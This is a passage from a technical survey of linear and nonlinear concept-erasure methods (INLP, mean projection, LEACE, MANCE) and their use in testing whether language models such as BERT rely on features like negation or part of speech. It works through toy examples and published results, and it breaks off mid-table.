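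Mean projection needs no probes. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) take the mean hidden state μ₁ of the texts with the feature and the mean μ₀ of the texts without it. They scale the difference d = μ₁ − μ₀ to length one to get w, then apply the same projection formula once. The gap between the two means is then d − (w·d)w = 0. In Jiang's example, the means differ equally in both coordinates, so w points along the diagonal and a single projection deletes both copies of y. On gendered word vectors, one mean projection did what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds.

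Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if every group has the same mean hidden state, no linear predictor of the feature has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This holds for any convex loss function, including the usual ones for training probes. The converse is also true, so equal means are both necessary and sufficient for linear removal. The proof of the forward direction replaces all of a linear predictor's outputs in each group with their average, which can't increase the expected loss when the loss is convex. Because the predictor is linear, this average is its output at the group's mean. If the groups share a mean, the average is the same for all of them, so it is a constant guess that does at least as well as the predictor.

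Many operations make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the mean squared distance between h and r(h):

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the hidden states. W rescales the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P projects onto the directions that covary with the feature after this rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no feature, both LEACE and mean projection move each vector parallel to the line joining the two group means. The distance differs because only LEACE adjusts for correlations between coordinates.

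He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE's guarantee holds on the data used to fit it but not automatically on new data, and that nonlinear predictors may still recover the feature. The guarantee also concerns loss, not accuracy. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, five texts with the feature have the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4, and five texts without it all have 0. Both means are 0, so LEACE would not change these numbers, but a threshold at 0.5 still classifies nine of the ten texts correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that outliers can spoil mean projection in this way, and LEACE has the same weakness.

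Affine concept editing changes the value that the projection leaves behind. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied it to language models that screen job applicants. For a direction u of length one, the operation is

h′ = h − (u·h − b)u, with b = ½(u·μ₁ + u·μ₀)

so every text ends up with the component b, halfway between the two groups, instead of zero. Zero can be far from anything the model normally computes. If the component is around 50 in one group and 52 in the other, setting it to zero moves a text about 25 times as far as the distance between the groups. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing made Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, although two other models tolerated it. With the midpoint, the two Gemma-3 models kept working and lost 1.1 and 3.7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general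 knowledge.

Affine concept editing sets the component along u to a fixed value, but this makes the means equal only if u points from one mean to the other. Karvonen and Marks compute u by dividing each coordinate of the mean difference by its standard deviation, which changes its direction slightly, so some linear information about the feature may remain.

### An example in which removal succeeds

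Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂. The first is 2 if the hypothesis contains a negation word and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the premise and hypothesis contradict each other and −1 if they don't. All four combinations are equally common. The model's probability for "contradiction" is σ(h₁ + 2h₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the model uses the meaning but also gives some weight to negation.

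The mean is (2, 0) with negation and (0, 0) without it, which gives w = (1, 0). Mean projection sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the second alone. The midpoint for affine concept editing is 1. (LEACE gives the same result as the midpoint here, because the two groups are equally large and the coordinates are uncorrelated.)

| Text | Hidden state | Original probability | After mean projection | After moving to midpoint |
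|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, contradiction | (2, 1) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Negation, no contradiction | (2, −1) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| No negation, contradiction | (0, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| No negation, no contradiction | (0, −1) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

For the two texts with negation, the removal effect under mean projection is (−0.10 − 0.38)/2 = −0.24. A perfect text edit would give the same value, because the altered hidden states are those of the same texts without negation. A model that computed σ(2h₂) would not change its output. The removal succeeds because negation has its own axis and is equally common with both answers. A real shortcut doesn't meet the second condition, since it is correlated with the answer by definition.

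Moving to the midpoint removes only half of the difference, so the effect on the texts with negation is about half as large, at −0.13. Averaged over all four texts, the effect is about −0.01, because it is positive for the texts without negation and negative for the others. A researcher who edits to the midpoint and averages over all the texts could easily conclude that this model ignores negation, so it is better to report the two groups separately.

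### Random directions and restored labels

Elazar and colleagues tested which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They trained INLP on 100,000 labelled tokens and used it to remove six properties, one at a time, from the last hidden state before the output layer. In their first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

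| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
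| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last column is the random-direction control. Almost any damage to a hidden state can hurt a model's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. If removing random directions does as much harm as removing the property, there is no evidence that the model uses the property. With the 12 parts of speech, INLP lowered performance by 32 points and removing random directions lowered it by between four and five, so most of the loss came from the particular directions that INLP removed.

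The errors support the same conclusion. In a second experiment, BERT had to predict masked words. After information about the 12 parts of speech was removed from its hidden states, it predicted words like "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of nouns and verbs it predicted rose from 200 to 3,982. We would expect this from a model that no longer has information about what kind of word fits.

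By contrast, removing information about where phrases start and end didn't hurt BERT at all, even though a probe could read it with about 84% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses this information in earlier layers and no longer needs it by the last. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and word accuracy after removal was 0.085 (p = 0.871), and they conclude that how easily a probe can read a property is a poor guide to whether the model uses it.

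That correlation is weak support for the conclusion. With six properties, only a correlation of about 0.89 or more would have been statistically significant. The losses also grew with every increase in the number of directions removed, from 22 to 738, so they may partly measure how much INLP deleted. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers can't be used to rank the properties by importance. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, because excessive damage from the removal can't explain why there was no loss.

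A random direction is also a fairly weak control. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) notes that a random direction in d dimensions has an expected squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction, or 0.13% in BERT's 768 dimensions. Hidden states also vary much more along some directions than others. In one experiment in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned direction accounted for 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance, while random directions averaged less than 0.3%. Removing the learned direction could therefore do more harm just because it removes more variance. Jiang adds a control that removes random directions with about as much variance as the probe's direction. Another option is to remove a direction learned from shuffled labels.

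The second control, restoration, tests whether losing this one property can explain the damage. Elazar and colleagues attached 32 extra numbers to each altered hidden state to encode the property's true value, then trained the output layer to use them. Accuracy returned to 97.3% with the 12 parts of speech and 92.7% with the 45 finer classes, but only to 73.8% with grammatical relations, so INLP must have deleted other useful information along with the relations.

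When Elazar and colleagues attached the correct labels to unaltered hidden states and trained the model further, accuracy rose three to four points above the original 94%. That higher accuracy is a better target than the original, because the labels and extra training help even when nothing has been removed. In the test with 45 parts of speech, accuracy was about five points below it.

### Repeating the test with mean projection and LEACE

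*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. The table gives word accuracy after each removal, with accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
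| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

INLP failed the random-direction control on the first two properties, where removing random directions did more harm than removing the learned ones. Mean projection and LEACE passed on all three. The pass/fail outcomes were the same when BERT had to predict masked words.

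INLP removed 779 directions for grammatical relations and 765 for the 45 parts of speech, from a space with 768 dimensions. Many of these directions overlapped, so removing them lowered the rank of the data (its number of independent directions) by 629 and 617, from an original 739. Random directions almost never overlap completely, so removing 779 of them leaves nothing and removing 765 leaves three dimensions. The random control therefore deleted more than INLP did, and matching the rank would have been fairer. We can't conclude from INLP's failure that the learned directions mattered less than random ones, only that a removal this large is impossible to interpret.

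The number of directions INLP removes also depends partly on chance. In the original experiment, it stopped after removing 585 directions for the 45 parts of speech and passed the control by a wide margin. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in training the probes.

Mean projection and LEACE removed one direction per class (41, 45 and 12 directions) and distorted the space much less. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each hidden state and its altered version. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

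| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The smaller removals, mean projection and LEACE, were nearly as thorough as INLP. With the 45 parts of speech, a probe scored 16.7% after mean projection, 16.3% after LEACE and 10.8% after INLP, while guessing the most common class scored 13.2%. With the 12 parts of speech, INLP was the method that left the probe slightly above guessing.

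When INLP removes less from the hidden states, it preserves other information but leaves too much of the feature in place. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scored a rank-8 version at 0.78 for preserving other information but only 0.33 for removing the target feature. Running more rounds removes more of the feature but also more of the other information.

Removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's score by 87 points in the original study, but in the new results it lowered the score by only 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Most of the original loss was therefore probably due to damage to other information in the hidden states. Removing the 45 parts of speech now has the largest effect. Mean projection and LEACE both passed the control, and both indicate that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the measured amount differs by a factor of two depending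 on the method.

The newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, also did better when the labels were restored. Accuracy returned to between 96.6% and 96.8% on all three properties, compared with 87.1%, 92.2% and 96.6% after INLP. But attaching the labels meant changing the output layer, and before the changed layer was trained, accuracy was only about 1% or less with either newer method. For grammatical relations under mean projection it was 0.24%, compared with 79.5% in the main test. Most of the recovery must therefore come from training the new output layer rather than from restoring the labels. Training the same layer without the labels would separate the two effects.

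The main figures come from a single run, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results in other runs. They couldn't obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries, so nobody has rechecked the phrase result. Their criticism of INLP applies less to that result, because INLP removed few directions there and did no measurable harm.

### Weights, labels, layers and tokens

A removal test requires access to the model's weights, or some other way to read and overwrite its hidden states as it runs. Researchers who can only send text to a company's model and read its replies can't run this test, though they can still edit the text.

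Even with access to the weights, it is easy to change the wrong vector. Some software returns a layer's output in two parts that must be added together. Jiang found that using one part alone gave a vector that differed from the true hidden state by 31% of its length in the middle of one model and by over 90% at either end. If the probe reads one vector and the removal alters another, the result does not show whether the model relies on the probe's feature.

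The test also needs labels for the feature. A short program can label negation words, but grammar requires a label for every token. Belrose and colleagues used an automatic tagger to label about four million tokens. Karvonen and Marks avoid token labels by averaging the hidden states over all the tokens in a text, so they only need to know which group each text belongs to.

The effect of removal also depends on the layer. Only a linear output layer follows the last hidden state, so removing the linear information there largely prevents the model from using the feature. Earlier in the model, the remaining layers are nonlinear and may recover the feature from what is left. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Removal from the later layers lowered those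 probes' accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

The layer where probes work best isn't necessarily the right one to test. In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, probes worked best several layers after the layer where removal did the most harm. Which layer appears to matter most can also depend on the removal method. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. The LEACE result is easier to believe because LEACE lowered the rank of the hidden states by 17, while INLP lowered it by 360.

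Belrose and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit and apply LEACE at the first layer, run the altered hidden states through to the next layer, and do the same there and at each later layer, because each removal changes the hidden states that later layers produce. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, scrubbing raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that also equalises the means raised it to 3.24, probably because it damaged more information unrelated to parts of speech.

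*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes a direction found to produce an unwanted kind of response. It removes the direction at all 80 layers of the model, since later layers could otherwise add it back. This lowered the number of unwanted responses from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 test items and from 23 to 5 in another set of 50. Removing a random direction instead gave 19 and 23.

Finally, the researcher has to decide which tokens' hidden states to alter. A classifier like BERT usually bases its answer on one vector that summarises the text, so altering that vector is enough at the last layer. If the researcher altered only that vector at an earlier layer, the hidden state for the word "not" would still contain the negation, and later layers could copy it back into the summary. Karvonen and Marks therefore edit every token at every layer. This makes it harder for later layers to recover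 the feature, but it is also more likely to damage other information, so the controls have to make the same edit at the same layers and tokens.

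## How removal goes wrong when the feature is correlated with the task

Mean projection worked perfectly in the earlier example partly because negation was equally common with both answers. If contradictions are more common among negated hypotheses, evidence of a contradiction helps predict whether a hypothesis has a negation word. A removal operation uses labelled examples to learn what to delete, so it may delete some of that evidence too. The model's output can then change even if the model never used negation.

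Kumar and colleagues studied this problem in INLP, which repeatedly projects out the directions that linear probes find. They proved that a probe for negation can use evidence of contradiction even when negation is perfectly readable from the hidden state.

### Why a probe for the shortcut also uses task information

The proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the probe's boundary and the nearest training point. A probe trained with the usual logistic loss approaches the same solution if a linear boundary can separate the groups and training runs long enough. The proof assumes conditions that should favour the probe. Each coordinate of the hidden state carries either task evidence or the shortcut, but not both, and the shortcut's coordinates are enough to predict its label perfectly.

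The best probe that uses only the shortcut has a few training points closest to its boundary. If the task coordinates can also separate those points by the shortcut's label, the maximum-margin probe will give the task coordinates some weight. Tilting the boundary slightly moves it away from all of those points at once, and a small enough tilt doesn't bring any other point too close. This widens the margin without improving the probe's accuracy.

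In an invented example, the hidden state is h = (m, s), where m is the task evidence and s is the shortcut, and the probe has four training points.

| Training point (m, s) | Has the shortcut | Distance from boundary, using only s | Distance from boundary, using direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | yes | 4 | 5 |
| (−3, 10) | yes | 10 | 6.2 |
| (−3, −4) | no | 4 | 5 |
| (3, −10) | no | 10 | 6.2 |

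Both probes classify every point correctly, but the slanted one has a margin of 5 and the other has a margin of 4. No probe can have a larger margin than 5, because (3, 4) and (−3, −4) are only 10 apart. A maximum-margin probe will therefore have w = (0.6, 0.8), even though s alone is enough to classify every point correctly.

### What the slanted direction does to a model that ignores the shortcut

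Suppose the model's score is 2m, so it ignores s completely. Take two texts with the same task evidence, one with the shortcut and one without, and project out w:

| Text | Hidden state | Score | After projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With shortcut | (1, 1) | 2 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.32 |
| Without shortcut | (1, −1) | 2 | (1.12, −0.84) | 2.24 |

If the model turns its score into a probability with the function σ used earlier, removal lowers the first text's probability from 0.88 to 0.58. A researcher would report a removal effect of −0.30 for a feature that the original model doesn't use. Removal also makes the altered model depend on the shortcut, because the projection replaces m with 0.64m − 0.48s, which changes the score to 1.28m − 0.96s.

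More rounds of INLP make this worse. After the first projection, two of the four training points are at (0, 0) and the others are at (−6.72, 5.04) and (6.72, −5.04). A new probe can still classify three of the four correctly, which is better than guessing, so INLP removes the one direction that is left. Every hidden state is then (0, 0), and the model can't tell the points apart. Kumar and colleagues proved that later projections can't undo the mixing from the first one, and that enough rounds can delete everything in the hidden state.

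The controls from the previous section don't detect this error. In a hidden state with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction would barely overlap with m, so removing it would do much less harm than removing w. Restoring the labels wouldn't reveal the error either. If we attach the true value of s to the altered state after the first round, a newly trained output layer can add 0.48s back to 0.64m − 0.48s and recover m exactly. This recovery would seem to show that the model had lost only the shortcut.

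### Testing removal on clean classifiers

To find out whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues needed models known not to use the feature. Ordinary training wouldn't provide them because, by the same argument about margins, a classifier trained on correlated data can give weight to the shortcut even when the task evidence would be enough for perfect accuracy. So they trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the feature, such as only hypotheses without negation. A feature that never varies can't help to predict the label, so any reliance that a test measures in one of these "clean classifiers" is a false positive.

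They did this for four tasks, using RoBERTa for the three real datasets and a sum of pretrained word vectors for the synthetic one. They then used INLP to remove the feature, keeping the task classifier frozen. They varied the correlation between feature and task in the data given to INLP. They measured this correlation by κ, the share of examples in which the two yes-or-no labels match. A κ of 0.5 means no correlation, and 1 means the labels always match.

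| Dataset | Task | Feature removed | Clean classifier's accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | contradiction or not | negation word in the hypothesis | random guessing for every κ above 0.5 |
| Twitter-PAN16 | does the tweet mention another user? | author's gender | below 60% for every κ above 0.5 |
| Twitter-AAE | positive or negative sentiment | author's race, inferred from wording and location | below 60% for every κ above 0.5 |
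| Synthetic text | does the sentence contain number words? | sentence length | 50% for every κ, including 0.5 |

Under amnesic probing, a drop in accuracy counts as a sign that the model was using the feature. Here that would have led to the wrong conclusion on all four datasets.

These results come after many rounds of INLP. A careful researcher would want to stop earlier, usually once a new probe can do no better than guess. But if the feature and task labels match in 80% of examples, a probe can predict the feature with 80% accuracy from the task evidence alone, so INLP may not reach that point until it has also removed the task evidence.

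Another option is to stop when the model's accuracy starts to fall. This can go wrong on the synthetic dataset, where researchers can change a sentence's length directly and measure the edit effect on the same model. With κ at 0.8, accuracy began to fall at about the seventh round of INLP. At that point, changing the length moved the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. Stopping there would have left a model that relied on length more than the original did, as in the two-coordinate example. The task is artificial, and adding up word vectors ties length closely to everything else in the hidden state, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

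A clean classifier is a useful control for any removal study. In a hypothetical example, removing negation lowers a normal model's accuracy by 15 points and a clean classifier's by 12. Most of the 15-point drop would then probably come from damage to task information. But simply reporting the three-point difference wouldn't be safe, because the two models have different hidden states and the same operation can damage them differently.

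### The spuriousness score

Researchers can also measure reliance without editing texts or altering hidden states. Kumar and colleagues look at the minority examples, where the usual correlation fails. In MultiNLI these are contradictions without a negation word and negated hypotheses that aren't contradictions. A model that relies on negation should do badly on them. Their spuriousness score compares the model's accuracy on these examples with a clean classifier's:

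spuriousness score = |1 − (model's minority accuracy / clean classifier's minority accuracy)|

If a clean classifier gets 80% of the minority examples right and the model gets 60%, the score is |1 − 60/80| = 0.25. The comparison with a clean classifier matters because minority examples might be harder for any model, which splitting SNLI into easy and hard parts did not account for.

On the synthetic dataset, this score had a correlation of 0.83 with the average change in probability when they edited the sentence length. That's encouraging, but they couldn't repeat the check on the real datasets because they had no direct edits there. The score also depends on how good the clean classifier is, and that classifier may be weaker regardless of the shortcut because it learns from only part of the data. Because the score uses an absolute value, a model that beats the clean classifier on minority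 examples also gets a positive score.

### Removing the feature during training

Adversarial removal trains the model and a probe together. The probe learns to predict the feature from the hidden states, while the model learns to do its task and make the probe fail. This produces a different model, so the method reduces reliance rather than measuring it in an existing model. Researchers often judge its success by the probe's accuracy, which can mislead in the same way as with INLP.

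On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score compared with ordinary training, but not close to zero. It did not significantly lower the score on the other three datasets. The probe's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped falling at roughly κ. We'd expect this even from a perfect removal, since the task evidence predicts the feature that well, but it doesn't show that the removal was perfect. Kumar and colleagues proved that a hidden state that still contains the shortcut can give the same probe accuracy as one that doesn't. Training can even push the model toward the state that contains the shortcut, because that state separates the task labels by a wider margin. When they started from a clean classifier, its spuriousness score rose after several rounds of adversarial training.

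### Do LEACE and balanced data solve the problem?

Ravfogel, the first author of INLP, accepts that the method is based on correlation and can find a direction quite different from the true one. He says that he and his colleagues had already acknowledged this, but that the methods are effective in practice and researchers can test how robust the directions are. This is a fair reply to the proof, which only proves that the error occurs under certain conditions, but a weaker one to the experiments, since three of the four datasets are real and INLP badly damaged a clean classifier on each. Whether INLP is effective also depends on what it is used for. Losing some information about people's occupations may be acceptable if the goal is to stop a linear classifier from recovering their gender, but it makes the result of a reliance test wrong.

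LEACE, which came out the year after these experiments, doesn't train a probe, so the argument about margins doesn't apply to it. But it has to make the average hidden state the same for texts with and without the feature. When the feature is correlated with the task, the average task evidence also differs between these two groups, so LEACE can remove some of that evidence too.

We can calculate the consequence for the model with score 2m. Suppose that m and s are each either 1 or −1, that both values are equally common, and that m and s agree in 80% of texts. The mean of m is then 0.6 with the shortcut and −0.6 without it. For these data, the LEACE formula simplifies to

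r(m, s) = (m − 0.6s, 0)

When m and s are correlated, the removal formula deletes s and also subtracts the part of m that s predicts. If m and s instead agree in half of the texts, the mean of m is zero in both groups and the formula becomes r(m, s) = (m, 0).

| Data used to fit LEACE | Score for (1, 1) | Score for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 2 | 2 |
| m and s agree in 80% of texts | 0.8 | 3.2 |
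| m and s agree in 50% of texts | 2 | 2 |

With correlated data, LEACE also makes a model that ignores the shortcut appear to rely on it. No operation can make s unpredictable without changing m, because m alone predicts s correctly 80% of the time.

Fitting LEACE on balanced data solves the problem in this example. For a yes-or-no feature, LEACE moves every hidden state parallel to the line joining the two group means, so it leaves m alone whenever the average m is the same in both groups. Balanced data don't guarantee this for INLP. In the table of four training points, m and s agree twice and disagree twice, and the probe still slants. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments at κ = 0.5, INLP didn't reduce the MultiNLI classifier to guessing, but it eventually destroyed the synthetic one.

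Real data is harder to balance than this suggests. A researcher can equalise the share of contradictions among hypotheses with and without negation, but if contradictions that use "not" are also more obvious, the average evidence will still differ between the two groups. Other features, such as length or word overlap, may also remain correlated with negation. Balancing can also require discarding most of the data. For the MNLI pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted, making the overlap rule fail as often as it holds would mean discarding about 1,900 of roughly 2,400 pairs. LEACE fitted on balanced data is still a much better choice than INLP on ordinary data, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will leave a clean classifier unaffected, so researchers should check that directly.

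### When part of the feature survives

Removal can also fail by leaving too much of the feature in place. If later layers can use what remains, the removal effect will be too small, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't rely on the feature.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* measures an operation's completeness, which is how fully it removes or changes the target feature, and its selectivity, which is how little it changes other features. The study trains separate validation probes for the target and the other feature on data in which the two are uncorrelated, so that a probe for one is unlikely to rely on the other. It then applies these probes to the altered hidden states.

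After a perfect removal, the validation probe should give every value of the feature the same probability. For a feature with k values, let δ be half the sum of the absolute differences between the probe's probabilities and equal ones. Then

completeness = 1 − δ × k / (k − 1)

If the probe assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the feature's two values after removal, δ is 0.3 and completeness is 0.4. Selectivity makes the same kind of comparison between the probe's probabilities for the other feature before and after removal. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean is called reliability.

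The test was to have BERT choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target feature was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the other feature was the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys"). The study compared methods that delete the target feature with methods that set it to the opposite value, for example by making the hidden state look as if the subject were "boys". These are the last-layer results, with each method at its most reliable setting:

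| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | deletes, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | deletes, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | sets to the other value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | sets to the other value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

INLP and AlterRep used the same probes, but INLP removes the component of the hidden state along the probes' directions, while AlterRep pushes the hidden state across the probes' boundaries. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear methods that set the feature's value were the most reliable. INLP and RLACE came last in nearly every layer.

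INLP may have removed more of the information than its low completeness suggests. Every English noun is singular or plural, so a hidden state without number is unlike anything the validation probe saw in training. Suppose the probe gives "singular" a probability of 90% for all such states, whatever the original subject was. Its answers then contain no information about the subject's number, but δ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2. The study suggests that unfamiliar hidden states may explain the low scores. But BERT's later layers could respond to these states just as arbitrarily, so unfamiliar states are still a problem for a removal test.

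The study also found that more reliable methods changed BERT's accuracy more, and presents this as support for its measure. Part of this pattern follows from what the methods are designed to do. BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time before any changes. Perfectly deleting the subject's number should reduce its accuracy to chance, a drop of about 49 points, while perfectly reversing the number should make BERT choose the wrong form almost every time.

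Setting a feature to another value handles unfamiliar hidden states better than deleting it does, but it doesn't solve the problem of correlation. If we reverse the component along the slanted direction w = (0.6, 0.8) instead of removing it, the state (1, 1) becomes (−0.68, −1.24). The score of the model that ignores s falls from 2 to −1.36, which is a larger false sign of reliance on s than deletion produces. AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 shows that it changed the other noun's grammatical number as well as the subject's.

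### How much linear removal leaves behind

The direct way to look for information about the feature that survives removal is to train a new nonlinear probe on the altered hidden states. Saillenfest and Lemberger did this in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) after applying LEACE to three datasets.

| Dataset | Feature | Probe accuracy before | After LEACE | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, BERT hidden states | gender | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
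| Word vectors | male or female association | 100% | 96.3% | 50% |
| Tweets | author's race, inferred from dialect | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50% |

On this evidence, LEACE hides the feature almost exclusively from linear probes. If a researcher applies it before the last layer and finds no effect, the result is therefore inconclusive.

LEOPARD searches for a projection that makes the whole distribution of hidden states the same for each value of the feature, whereas LEACE only equalises the means. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. The best version applies LEACE first. On the biographies, keeping 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions lowered the gender probe's accuracy to 55.9%, close to guessing. But the accuracy of a classifier trained to predict occupation from the altered states also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping 350 dimensions preserved more information about both occupation (72.7%)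 and gender (67.4%).

Correlation probably explains part of this loss of accuracy, because some of the occupations in the biographies are mostly male or mostly female. The tweets are balanced between dialects and between happy and sad, and removal lowered task accuracy less on them. Two older nonlinear methods reduced the dialect probe's accuracy to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. On the biographies, the same two methods lowered occupation accuracy by 24 and 29 points and still left gender slightly more predictable than by guessing. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the encoder and the number of labels (28 occupations and two sentiments), so the comparison only suggests that correlation is responsible.

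*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested newer and larger models, removing three features (sycophancy, gender and safety) from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. On average, a new nonlinear probe was still about 19 points better than guessing after LEACE and about 14 points better after INLP. The results differed greatly between features, and linear methods were already enough to remove sycophancy.

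MANCE removes nonlinear information in small steps. It trains a nonlinear probe and finds the direction in which changing a hidden state would most affect the probe's answer. It then keeps only the part of that direction along which similar, unaltered hidden states also vary, and moves the hidden state a short distance along it. It retrains the probe every eight steps. Restricting the direction is meant to keep hidden states within the small part of the available space that those from real text occupy, because moving them outside it is thought to damage other information.

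The full version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and a correction for differences in covariance. Avitan and colleagues allowed at most three points of damage to a related task, such as predicting profession when removing gender. MANCE++ stayed within this limit in 37 of the 39 combinations of model and feature, and in those 37 the probe did no better than guessing on average. A version that took steps of similar size in any direction stayed within the limit in only 30 combinations and left the probe almost ten points above guessing, so restricting the direction seems to help a lot.

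These results are probably a little optimistic, because MANCE produces a series of altered states and Avitan and colleagues chose the best step for each combination using the same test data they report results on. They also point out that a different probe might still recover the feature, and that they only checked for damage to tasks they had labels for.

Both studies judge what the removal preserved by how accurately a separate classifier predicts a task label from the altered states. This is a further problem for a test of reliance, because that accuracy can stay the same while the original model's score changes. In the LEACE example with correlated data, m − 0.6s always has the same sign as m, so a separate classifier could predict the task label perfectly before and after removal, even though the original model's score for (1, 1) falls from 2 to 0.8.

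## Why two sound tests can still give different answers

The disagreements described so far arise when an edit changes the label or the wording, or when a removal deletes too much or too little. But the results can differ even when both tests work perfectly, so that the edit changes the feature and keeps the correct answer, and the removal deletes only the information about the feature. The edit effect shows what the model would output if the feature had another value, while the removal effect shows what it would output if its later layers had no information about the value. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* points out that there may be no text that corresponds to this second state.

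Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put both kinds of change on one scale. They studied single neurons in models that judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. If a neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with m halfway between them, then setting the neuron to any value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

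The original value has λ = 1, the partner's value has λ = −1, and the midpoint has λ = 0. Switching the value moves the neuron from λ = 1 to λ = −1, and an ideal removal moves it halfway, to λ = 0. If the output changes linearly with λ, the removal effect is half the switching effect and has the same sign, so the two tests give the same answer about whether the model uses the signal.

Many removals don't set the feature to the midpoint between the pair's two values. If the neuron's values are 3 and 5, setting it to zero gives λ = 4 for the statement with value 3, which makes its signal four times as strong, and λ = −4 for its partner, which reverses the signal at four times its original strength. Replacing the value with the dataset's average is close to neutral over many pairs, but not for every individual pair.

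### A feature that matters only in combination

The effect of negation isn't linear because it depends on the rest of the sentence. Let n be −1 if the hypothesis is negated and +1 if it isn't. Let p be +1 if the premise makes the statement without its negation true, and −1 if it makes it false. Leaving neutral pairs aside, the premise entails the hypothesis when n·p = +1. A model that handles negation correctly might give entailment a probability of σ(3np), which is 0.95 for entailed hypotheses and 0.05 for the others.

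Suppose a premise describes a man sleeping on a bench and the hypothesis is "The man is not awake". Then n = −1, and p = −1 because "The man is awake" is false, so the product is +1. A label-preserving edit changes the hypothesis to "The man is asleep", with n = +1 and p = +1. The product is still +1 and the model still outputs 0.95, so the edit effect is zero.

Perfect removal sets n to 0, so the product is 0 for every pair and the model always outputs 0.5. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though it never used negation as a sign of contradiction.

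Suppose a second model also has the shortcut, so that negation makes entailment less likely whatever the sentence means. Its output probability is σ(3np + n). The table compares the two models on negated hypotheses, half of which are entailed.

| Measurement | Sound model | Model with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
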